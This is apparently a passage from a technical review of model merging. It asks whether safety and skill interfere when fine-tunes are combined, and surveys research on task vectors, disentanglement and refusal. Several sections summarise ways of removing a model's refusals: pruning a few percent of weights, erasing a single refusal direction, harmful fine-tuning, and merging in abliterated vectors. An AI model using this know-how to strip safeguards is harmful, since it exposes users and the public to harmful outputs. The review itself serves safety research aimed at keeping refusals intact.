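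Merging can also add a skill by degrees. A plant has zero, one or two copies of an allele, whereas a merge coefficient can be 0.3 or 1.7 and can differ between layers. Even if the same weights affect both skill and safety, a partial merge might give most of the skill with little loss of safety, provided the two respond differently to the coefficient. Breeders can't adjust a pleiotropic gene this way, though they can sometimes find a milder allele.

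Averaging, the simplest merge, has no real equivalent in inheritance. A line that breeds true has one parent's allele or the other's at each gene, and both alleles have already worked in living plants. Averaging usually gives a weight a value that neither model had. Repeated averaging with the aligned parent does follow the backcross formula exactly, with the specialist's share halving each time. But after four averages, only a sixteenth of every difference from the aligned parent is left, including the differences that the skill needs. A breeder keeps the wanted gene intact through any number of backcrosses by selecting for it each time.

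Merged models take little compute to make and fairly little to test. A rice breeding programme may get a few hundred plants and a generation or two per year, while someone with a good computer can produce and score many merges in a day. This makes a large search practical. For example, researchers could use the equivalent of genomic selection by scoring several hundred merges with random coefficients for each layer, then fitting a model that predicts the scores from the coefficients.

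Testing many merges makes it easy to pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose someone tests 100 merges on 100 harmful prompts each, and every merge has a true answer rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one merge will answer no more than one prompt. The chosen merge therefore needs a second test on prompts that weren't used to select it. The tests also need to predict how the merge will behave in use. Kroupin and colleagues partly blame the poor record of wild genes in wheat on selecting plants by seedling measurements in growth chambers, which often fail to predict yield in a field. A merge chosen for its refusals on a fixed set of prompts may also fail once users start rephrasing their requests.

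## When do two fine-tunes interfere once their weights are combined?

If safety and task skills change together after a merge, the cause is how the network responds to the combined weight changes, because the arithmetic of merging does not link the two.

The ideal case is weight disentanglement, in which each task vector acts only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined it formally. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. Each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and no two sets overlap. The network is weight-disentangled around the base θ₀ if, over the range of coefficients in use,

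f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside all the sets

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall with a disentanglement error. This is the fraction of task 1's inputs on which the merged model and the model with only task 1's vector give different answers, plus the corresponding fraction for task 2.

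If the property held exactly for a mathematics vector and a safety vector, both added with a coefficient of 1, the merged model would answer mathematics questions just as the specialist does and harmful requests just as the aligned parent does, which is full separation. Full separation does not imply the property, because two models can get the same score with different answers. The definition also does not cover inputs that belong to both tasks. A request for working ransomware is both a programming task and a harmful request, so a model merged from a coding specialist and an aligned parent cannot match both parents on it.

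### The direct effect and the interaction

Let S(θ) be a safety score, with higher values safer. Call the skill's task vector a and the safety task vector b, and add them with coefficients α and β. If the changes are small enough, a second-order Taylor expansion around the base approximates the merged model's score:

S(θ₀ + αa + βb) ≈ S(θ₀) + [β g·b + ½β² bᵀHb] + [α g·a + ½α² aᵀHa] + αβ aᵀHb

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast S changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry for two weights measures how much changing one alters the effect of changing the other.

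The first bracket is the safety vector's effect on safety by itself. The second is the skill vector's direct effect on safety, which is present even without a safety vector. The last term is the interaction between the two vectors, and it is zero if either is absent. The direct effect and the interaction are both interference because they are changes in safety caused by adding a vector meant for skill.

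The direct effect resembles pleiotropy because one change affects two traits, but the match is exact only if the task vector is treated as a single unit. The product g·a is a sum over billions of weights, and the weights that reduce safety may differ from those that produce the skill. If so, the loss is closer to linkage drag, and a more selective merge could avoid it. The interaction corresponds to epistasis because the skill vector's effect on safety depends on whether the safety vector is present.

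A network with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show both. Let its safety score be

S = y − 0.6x − 0.3xy

with the base at x = 0, y = 0. The skill vector is (1, 0) and the safety vector is (0, 1).

| Model | x | y | Direct effect (−0.6x) | Interaction (−0.3xy) | Safety S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety vector only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Skill vector only | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
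| Both in full | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Skill vector halved | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both halved (plain averaging) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.075 | 0.125 |
| Safety vector at 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 1.01 |

The two task vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), and they change different weights. Yet adding both in full cuts safety from 1 to 0.1, and halving the skill vector brings it back only to 0.55. Orthogonal task vectors therefore do not guarantee independent traits. To have no first-order effect on safety, the skill vector must be orthogonal to the gradient of the safety score, here (−0.6, 1), rather than to the safety vector. Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence of independence in a large model, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

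How much a skill lowers safety also depends on the starting model. Adding this skill vector lowers safety by 0.6 in the base model but by 0.9 in the aligned model at (0, 1), because there the interaction is part of the vector's direct effect. A specialist fine-tuned from a chat model can therefore lose safety through an interaction even though there is only one task vector to measure.

In this example, a safety coefficient of 2.3 restores full safety without reducing the skill. This would work in a real network only if the larger safety vector did not damage the skill and the second-order formula still held that far from the base. The second condition is doubtful, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found little disentanglement error in a small region around the base, but more once both coefficients exceeded 1.

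### Why adding task vectors works at all

An early explanation was that fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

If this were exact, H would be zero and the effects of two vectors on the output would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image classification tasks, including car models, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and added the eight task vectors together.

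Putting the same task vectors into the linear formula lowered the smallest model's merged accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, so task arithmetic in ordinary networks must also use their non-linear behaviour. But the linearised merge kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary merge. Disentanglement only measures whether a merged model behaves like the single-task models it combines, and those models can be bad at their tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning had relied on non-linear behaviour to learn the tasks, so removing it afterwards removed the interactions between task vectors but also part of what each vector had learned.

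Fine-tuning the linearised model from the start mostly solves this, because training then produces vectors that work without curvature. Merges of these vectors beat ordinary merges on both measures, by up to 5.8 points of accuracy, though the advantage was smaller for the largest of the three models. Subtracting a task vector also removed more of the task skill from linearised models. Accuracy on that task fell to 10.9%, against 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on a control task was similar.

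Even in a linear network, the direct effect g·a remains. Linearity makes the vectors' effects add up, but disentanglement also requires each vector to affect only inputs from its own task, which depends on what the network has already learned. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment from random weights, the small model reached 48.5% on single tasks, but the merged model reached 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one. They concluded that disentanglement arises in pretraining.

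*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes disentanglement to tasks using different internal features of the network. It proves that two tasks with no features in common are disentangled, assuming the linear approximation holds. It also proves that such a network has orthogonal groups of weights, and shows that the angles between weight vectors in CLIP cluster tightly around 90°. But the angles between random vectors with as many dimensions would cluster in much the same way, so the measurement gives little support to the theory.

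Tasks usually share features, so Liu and colleagues change the fine-tuning instead. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is smallest when the columns of ΔW are orthogonal and have length 1. It acts on one task at a time and uses no information about the tasks to be merged in later. Liu and colleagues argue that it nonetheless limits the length of each task vector and pushes different task vectors closer to orthogonal. They measured the effect on angles in CLIP.

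The next table gives both teams' results for the smallest CLIP model. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which roughly estimates how well the separate specialists performed.

| Experiment | Accuracy after merging | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Implied single-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 93% |
| 2023, same vectors in a linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 70% |
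| 2023, fine-tuning a linearised model | 76.5% | 85.4% | 90% |
| 2026, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
| 2026, with the orthogonality penalty | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |

The penalty raises the share of single-task accuracy kept after merging by 16 points but raises merged accuracy by only 3, apparently because the specialists themselves got worse. On the largest model, the merge kept 100.08% of single-task accuracy, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept suggests that this model's specialists fell from about 94% to 88%. The method is still useful, since the merged models improved by 2 to 4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. But a developer who wants to keep a specialist's full skill should compare the merge with the best available specialist, not one the penalty has weakened.

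The proofs assume the linear approximation, which sets the interaction term to zero, so they cannot show that orthogonality prevents interactions. Both papers also use image classifiers, whose tasks have clearly separate inputs, whereas harmful and ordinary requests are much harder to tell apart.

### Measuring the interaction in language models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interaction in language models directly. They trained each skill as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen base model, then merged the adapters into the base two at a time. For each pair, they tried a grid of 49 coefficient combinations, with each coefficient ranging from 0 to 1.2.

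At each point they recorded the scores the model gave to every possible next word fragment. They also worked out what those scores would be if the two vectors did not interact:

predicted scores = scores with a alone + scores with b alone − scores of the base

In the two-weight example, the same sum predicts a safety score of 1 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.4 for the full merge. The actual score is 0.1, so the interaction is −0.3. This method subtracts each vector's whole separate effect, including its own curvature. Zhu and colleagues turned both sets of scores into probabilities, measured how far apart the two distributions were, and divided by how far the merged model had moved from the base. They also rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, so that a pair could not look additive just because its vectors were short.

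On programming prompts, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the safety vector interacted with the code vector much more than the mathematics vector did. The ratio was about 2.5% for code plus mathematics and 8.5% for code plus safety, compared with 0.5% or less for code plus a random direction of the same length.

The difference depended heavily on the type of prompt. It was 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but 0.1 on mathematics problems. On prompts from the safety data it was 2.0 points, with an error range that included zero, though it was clearly positive in a smaller and a larger Qwen model. At 7 billion parameters the difference grew to 9.5 points on programming prompts and 10.6 on instructions, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

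Before training new adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues also predicted that both would interact more with safety or general instruction-following than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched the prediction. Of the nine new pairs, safety plus translation had the highest average ratio, 16.6%, and mathematics plus translation had the lowest, 6.1%.

The format of the prompt had a large effect on the gap between the pairs. On 60 public programming prompts given as plain text, the gap was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers put the same prompts in the instruction template used in training. In a chat template that the adapters had never seen, it grew to 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that it would shrink there too. Zhu's companion study found that the training template makes the separate effects of the vectors much larger,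 so the interaction remains but becomes a small fraction of the total.

This matters for safety tests, which often use a single template. If users reach the model only through the training template, the small ratio may be the relevant one. But anyone who downloads an open model can choose a different format, so a merge needs testing in several formats.

These measurements show that a safety vector can interact strongly with a skill vector, but not whether the merged model becomes less safe, because the ratio measures the interaction's size, not its direction. Zhu and colleagues also did not measure harmful response rates. Their measurements mainly cover the first word fragment of each answer. When they had the merged models write whole programs and ran the programs, the difference between the pairs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

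*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) goes further and reports that interference measured from a model's outputs does not track the collapse of merged models. One of its experiments shifted a merged model's internal activations by vectors of equal length, at different angles to the interaction. Inside the network too, a shift orthogonal to the interaction could still do damage. Such shifts were expected to do almost nothing, but those in random directions did a little harm, and those taken from a different pair of tasks did several times as much. Only a shift directly against the interaction helped at full length.

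### Averaging dilutes each parent

Some of the skill lost in a merge comes from scaling rather than interference. Averaging two models multiplies each task vector by 0.5, and averaging three multiplies each by a third, so even perfectly disentangled skills would get weaker. With two models, raising both coefficients from 0.5 to 1 would restore the full vectors and double their first-order direct effect, but it would also quadruple the interaction.

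*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this dilution to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that under blending, each cross would halve a rare useful trait until it disappeared. Mendel's discovery that genes pass on whole answered this objection for living things, but the objection still applies to averaged weights.

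To see how much dilution hurts performance, Gilestro trained three LoRA specialists, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy versions of the tasks, merged models beat every specialist overall. With a base of 0.5 billion parameters, the merge scored 0.65 and the best specialist 0.59, averaged over five training runs. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. An unrelated base model gave a similar result. At the smallest size, the advantage was statistically clear for a TIES merge but not for the plain average, which was ahead in four of the five runs.

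On deliberately hard tasks, the model made by averaging the 7-billion-parameter specialists' weights scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist. Routing, which keeps all the specialists and sends each question to the right one, scored 0.50. On the unrelated base model, averaging scored 0.17, which was worse than the best specialist, and routing scored 0.33.

Gilestro attributes the contrast to how much fine-tuning had added. The large base model could already do most of the easy tasks, so cutting a specialist's contribution to a half or a third had little effect on scores. Fine-tuning had added more on hard tasks, so averaging diluted more. There, averaging scored about a fifth less than routing on the large base and about half as much as routing on the unrelated one. Safety may behave more like the hard tasks when a merge includes a raw base model's fine-tune, since a raw base has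 little tendency to refuse, but Gilestro did not test safety.

### Can anyone predict a bad merge from its parents?

A developer could decide whether to merge two models by comparing their task vectors if interference depended mainly on the geometry of the weights. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialist models, built to vary three possible causes of damage separately. Some pairs learned contradictory answers to the same prompts, some trained on the same prompts without contradiction, and the rest trained for longer on unrelated tasks. Gilestro measured how much accuracy each merge lost compared with sending every task to the parent trained on it.

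The best predictors compared the two parent models' answers to the same questions before merging. The more often the answers differed, the greater the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Neither the distance nor the angle between the weight changes had a detectable relationship with damage. With only 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant, so disagreement between the parents' answers is a promising but not yet established predictor.

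In an earlier version of the experiment, the angle between the weight changes looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. That version left out pairs that shared prompts but did not conflict, and adding them reduced the correlation to 0.03. The angle had reflected shared training data, which happened to coincide with conflict in the first set of pairs. Other studies that use weight similarity to predict merge results may have the same flaw.

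In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did find a link between the parents' weights and the effect of merging. Among published merges of models based on Mistral-7B, the more similar the parents' weights were, the closer the merge's average score was to the mean of its parents' scores, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 in magnitude. Similarity predicted less reliably whether the merge scored above or below that mean. This is compatible with Gilestro's result, since parents that are nearly the same have little to gain or lose from merging, whatever their skills.

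Other recent evidence mostly agrees with Gilestro. Zhu and colleagues found that simple summaries of the weights failed to predict how new pairs of tasks would interact. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that merging methods designed around the geometry of the weights did not substantially reduce interference between adapters in the settings tested.

Merges broke when the fine-tunes contradicted each other. In one experiment, Gilestro taught two specialists to sort lists in opposite directions when the prompt did not specify one. Each specialist scored between 0.23 and 0.25 when graded by its own sort order. In the three runs with full conflict, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16. When the specialists learned separate tasks, training them for twelve passes through the data instead of one raised the merged model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.95, even though their weights had moved further apart.

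This result seems discouraging for safety, because an aligned parent and a specialist that has lost its safety training directly contradict each other on harmful requests: the first refuses and the second complies. But the developer only needs to keep the refusal, so the merge succeeds if the merged model behaves like the aligned parent on harmful requests and like the specialist on everything else. The sorting experiment suggests a further risk, that the merged model behaves like neither parent and gives a poor answer of its own.

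### Merging with an ancestor

Gilestro also followed a population of models for six generations. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. In each generation, every lineage learned a new skill, such as reading comprehension or answering science questions, from a public dataset while also training on examples of its old skills. Some lineages then merged with another.

Lineages that merged with a contemporary in every generation ended with an average accuracy of 0.27. Those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended with 0.66, and they did better than the first group in every training run. Lineages that never merged reached 0.80, so both kinds of compulsory merging lowered accuracy in this population. A rule that rejected any merge scoring below its unmerged parent avoided the collapse and ended with 0.79.

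Gilestro's explanation is that an ancestor lacks only the newest skills and has learned nothing in a conflicting way. Conflict cannot be the only cause, because some lineages collapsed before they learned the two skills with contradictory answer formats. The number of generations also mattered, perhaps because the adapters had trained for longer or held more skills, but the experiment could not separate these two possibilities.

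Merging a specialist back with the chat model it came from is also a merge with an ancestor and resembles a backcross, so the result is encouraging. However, the explanation only partly carries over. The two models respond similarly to most requests, but if the specialist has lost some of its safety, they respond differently to harmful ones, where the developer wants to restore the chat model's behavior.

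Gilestro's evidence comes only from simulated populations with epistasis, where combining two successful parents could produce offspring worse than either because recombination broke up sets of genes that worked together. Gilestro lists the same effect in language models as an untested hypothesis. The interaction that Zhu and colleagues measured is the closest to a direct test, but it concerns the model's output probabilities, not the merged model's task performance.

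### What task vectors have in common

Two task vectors can also interfere because they partly encode the same ability. Most specialized models start from a model that already follows instructions, and fine-tuning them on questions and answers reinforces that ability along with the new skill. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* that adding several such vectors adds the instruction-following part several times, which makes the merged model's output worse.

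LATA tries to reduce this shared part layer by layer. It subtracts the base model from the instruction-following model to get an instruction vector, then subtracts the same base from the specialist to get a vector that contains both instruction-following and the skill. For each layer, LATA computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. It gives the specialist's changes low weight in layers where the similarity is high, and full or nearly full weight where it is low.

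In one experiment with a Llama model fine-tuned to stop refusing, about 90% of the layers had a similarity above 0.95. Part of that similarity is built into the comparison, because the second vector contains the first. Even if the skill vector were orthogonal to the instruction vector and a third as long, the similarity would be about 0.95. High values therefore do not prove that the skill vector itself contains much instruction-following.

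Chen and colleagues merged a mathematics vector, a programming vector, and a vector from an abliterated model into an instruction-following Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They treated the loss of refusals as a third ability to transfer, which is the opposite of what a safety developer would want. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. HumanEval, the programming test, runs the code the model writes.

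| Method and coefficient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, 0.5 | 84.3% | 64.6% | 1.75 |
| LATA, 0.5 | 85.1% | 65.9% | 1.42 |
| Task arithmetic, 1.0 | 71.7% | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| LATA, 1.0 | 82.7% | 62.8% | 2.64 |

LATA gave better skills and less harmful answers than plain task arithmetic at the same coefficient. But for this model, LATA multiplies each vector's layers by weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average it adds about half as much of each vector. Plain task arithmetic at 0.5 beats LATA at 1.0 on all three measures. Some of LATA's advantage, and perhaps most of it at the higher coefficient, may therefore come from adding less rather than from choosing the right layers. A fair test would compare the two at the same total amount of change.

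LATA did less well in a merge of the same three abilities into a Llama model. Compared with task arithmetic, it improved mathematics from 66.3% to 73.2% but lowered programming from 29.9% to 23.8%. A shared component is plausible, and it is one reason a skill vector might affect refusals, since developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse in the same stage of training. Chen and colleagues did not separate instruction-following from refusal.

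### More elaborate merging methods do not remove the problem

Several merging methods try to reduce interference using only the weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* compared six of them on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each base, the researchers merged two to twelve public fine-tunes, trying fifteen random selections at each size below twelve. They tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks of general ability.

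Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably gave noticeable gains. Merging all twelve fine-tunes this way improved on the base model by about 1 percentage point on average, and every task-arithmetic merge of six or more beat the base. TIES gained only 0.13 points with twelve models, partly because the researchers chose a coefficient of 0.1 after tuning, which kept its merges close to the base.

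The methods that rearranged the task vectors most did worst. TSV-Merge keeps the main directions of each task vector and makes them orthogonal to those of the other tasks before adding them. With twelve models, it scored 2.4 points below the base. Iso-C, which adds the task vectors and then gives every direction in the sum equal strength, scored 5.4 points below. Both methods also moved the weights much further from the base than the others did, and the researchers think this caused the damage. The second-order formula is consistent with that explanation, because its curvature and interaction terms grow with the square of the size of the change. But the researchers did not scale these weight changes down to the same size as those of the other methods, so they cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of making the vectors orthogonal.

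The results for pairs are the most relevant to merging one specialist with one aligned parent, and they are weaker. Only 49% of two-model task arithmetic merges beat the base, and the average change was close to zero. TIES beat the base in 78% of pairs, but by only 0.11 points on average. Random public fine-tunes are a hard test because most of them scored below their own base model before merging. None of the sixteen benchmarks tested harmful requests, so a method that ranks well on them could still lose the aligned parent's refusals.

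## Do safety and skill lie in different parts of the weights?

Merging would be much easier if refusing harmful requests depended on one small set of weights and mathematical skill on another. An ordinary merge would then lose safety only because it copied the specialist's changes to the safety weights along with the rest, and a developer could avoid the loss by leaving those weights unchanged. If the same weights serve both purposes, safety and skill are harder to separate, because changing the weights for one can affect the other. Researchers have found small parts of a model that control refusal, but they have also found that the directions in which alignment changes the weights are not specific to safety.

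### Small parts of a model that control refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful prompts but not for general tasks. They found that about 3% of the weights fit this description. When they disabled fewer than 3% of the smaller model's weights, it answered nearly every harmful prompt. Its average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

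The 3% excludes weights that general tasks also rely on. When Wei and colleagues disabled the weights that ranked highest for safety, whether or not other abilities needed them, Llama-2's accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the weights most important for refusing therefore matter for other tasks too, probably because refusing a request requires understanding it. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment separately, than in the attention layers, which carry information between fragments.

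Other evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

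Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In a Gemma model, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

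Many weight matrices in every layer contribute to a direction in the activations, so finding a direction does not identify a location in the weights. *When Skills Meet Safety* reports a test on the weights themselves, in which removing one refusal-related direction from the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its harmful response rate from 20% to 64%. Its score fell from 80% to 79% on GSM8K and from 74% to 73% on MMLU. The small loss of skill is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers found the direction by comparing Qwen with an abliterated version, and people who make abliterated models try to keep their other abilities intact. Still, the result leaves little doubt that Qwen can do mathematics without the weights' contribution to refusing.

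Even if safety and skill lie in different weights, learning mathematics may still disturb a model's refusals. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this when they fine-tuned the smaller Llama-2 model on harmless instructions from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. Training on 100 examples raised the harmful response rate to 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of all the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing made a large difference only when the fine-tuning was very light. After ten examples, the rate was 53% with nothing frozen and 23% with 67% frozen.

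Changes elsewhere in the network can override refusals even if the weights that normally produce them stay the same, much as one gene can mask the effect of another in plants (epistasis). So a merge that copies the aligned parent's safety weights exactly could still be unsafe.

### Do the main alignment directions contain only safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea of a safety subspace, a small set of directions in weight space that encodes safe behaviour. They used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each one, they subtracted the weights of the raw base model from those of its published aligned version:

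Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

They then applied singular value decomposition to every matrix in this difference. The technique breaks a matrix into directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounts for. If the columns of U are the top k directions, the matrix

P = UUᵀ

is a projection onto them. Suppose that someone fine-tunes the aligned model again, which changes its weights by Δ_T. Then PΔ_T is the part of the new change that lies along the main alignment directions, and (I − P)Δ_T is everything else. Ponkshe and colleagues call the first operation parallel projection and the second orthogonal projection.

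The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the new change survives a parallel projection:

energy kept = ‖PΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Any projection keeps some of the energy, and any part of an update has some effect on behaviour, so the researchers needed controls. One control used k directions picked at random from the alignment difference's full list, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix. If the main alignment directions are special, they should behave differently from both.

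In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update along the chosen directions and tested the resulting models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

The retained energy increased linearly with the number of directions and was about the same for the alignment directions as for both controls. It was also about the same for the mathematics update and the harmful update, so harmful fine-tuning did not concentrate its changes along the main alignment directions.

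The effect on behaviour did depend on the directions. The table gives the results for three of the models when the projection kept half of the possible directions.

| Model and test | Aligned model | Main alignment directions | Random alignment directions | Random matrix | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 47% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
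| Llama-3.2 1B, GSM8K | 13% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | 20% | 26% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 | 3.41 |

The main alignment directions made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are not specific to safety, because any change along them has a large effect on behaviour, which is a form of pleiotropy.

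That conclusion fits the two small models better than Llama-2 7B. In that larger model, the main alignment directions accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 25% for the controls. They accounted for 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50%. The mathematics figures are coarse because the gain is only ten points and scores are rounded to the nearest point. Still, alignment directions may matter more for safety than for skill in some models, though they clearly matter for both.

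Another, simpler reason these directions would carry skill is that alignment training taught the models much more than safety. It raised GSM8K scores from 21% to 47% in Qwen-2.5 1.5B and from 5% to 20% in Llama-2 7B. A subspace built from the whole difference between a raw model and a finished chat model is therefore unlikely to contain only safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiments with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. The results were similar, but the fine-tuned models were not very safe. After this training, Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the raw base model and 1.74 for the published chat model. The safety-only directions therefore came from models that had learned only part of the safe behaviour. A later check that trained with direct preference optimization instead agreed with the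 main results, but it covered only the Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

### Can a filter take the harmful part out of a fine-tune?

The next experiment resembles merging an unsafe specialist. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics data in which about 20% of the examples were harmful, so a single update contained both the skill and the harm. They then removed the part of the update along the main alignment directions, hoping to lose the harm and keep the skill.

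Removing more directions reduced both skill and harmfulness. Removing the main alignment directions reduced mathematical skill faster than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so it was a worse way to filter out harm.

The evidence for this is in the team's graphs. Their results table for the contaminated models appears beside the discussion of removal, but its caption describes parallel projection, and the numbers match the caption. When the projection uses 99% of the directions, Qwen-2.5 3B scores 69% on GSM8K, close to the fully fine-tuned model's 73%. If the projection had removed those directions, the score would have been near the aligned model's 61%. The table therefore shows the results of keeping the alignment directions and is only indirect evidence about filtering.

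It allows a comparison with the standard for separation if we treat the aligned model as the aligned parent, the contaminated model as the specialist, and the harmfulness score as a stand-in for the harmful response rate.

| Model, keeping half of the directions | Skill kept | Safety recovered | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B, main alignment directions | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, random alignment directions | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
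| Qwen-2.5 3B, random matrix | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 7B, main alignment directions | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Llama-2 7B, random alignment directions | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Llama-2 7B, random matrix | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |

A sum of 1 means a one-for-one exchange, and full separation would give nearly 2. Across all five models, the sums ranged from about 0.7 to 1.3, and the main alignment directions did not differ consistently from random ones. Splitting the update this way mostly made it smaller.

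In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores barely changed, so the filtered models had not become less harmful by losing general ability. They also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so over-refusal did not explain the results either. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, projecting a single layer at a time worked no better than projecting all layers.

### How much do the updates overlap?

The alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. To search more widely, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest set of top directions that accounted for a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are two such sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, then

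overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the sets are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Two random sets in a space of d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which served as the baseline.

If alignment improved safety and harmful fine-tuning reduced it through a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with a mathematics update. All the pairs overlapped more than random sets would, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates in the models the team highlights, and between the mathematics and alignment updates in the safety-tuned models.

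Mathematics and harmful fine-tuning may overlap partly because the team trained both from the same aligned model with the same settings. A shared starting point cannot explain the result for the safety-tuned models, because the safety update started from the raw base model and the mathematics update did not. Harmful fine-tuning evidently does not just reverse what alignment did. This is consistent with the freezing experiment on Llama-2, where refusals disappeared although most of the weights responsible for them had not changed.

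The last experiment applied the same measure to activations. The researchers gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of competition mathematics and two of harmful or toxic text. Activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. The result also held at earlier positions in the text, and when the researchers replaced the mathematics with harmless prompts that resemble ones a model might refuse.

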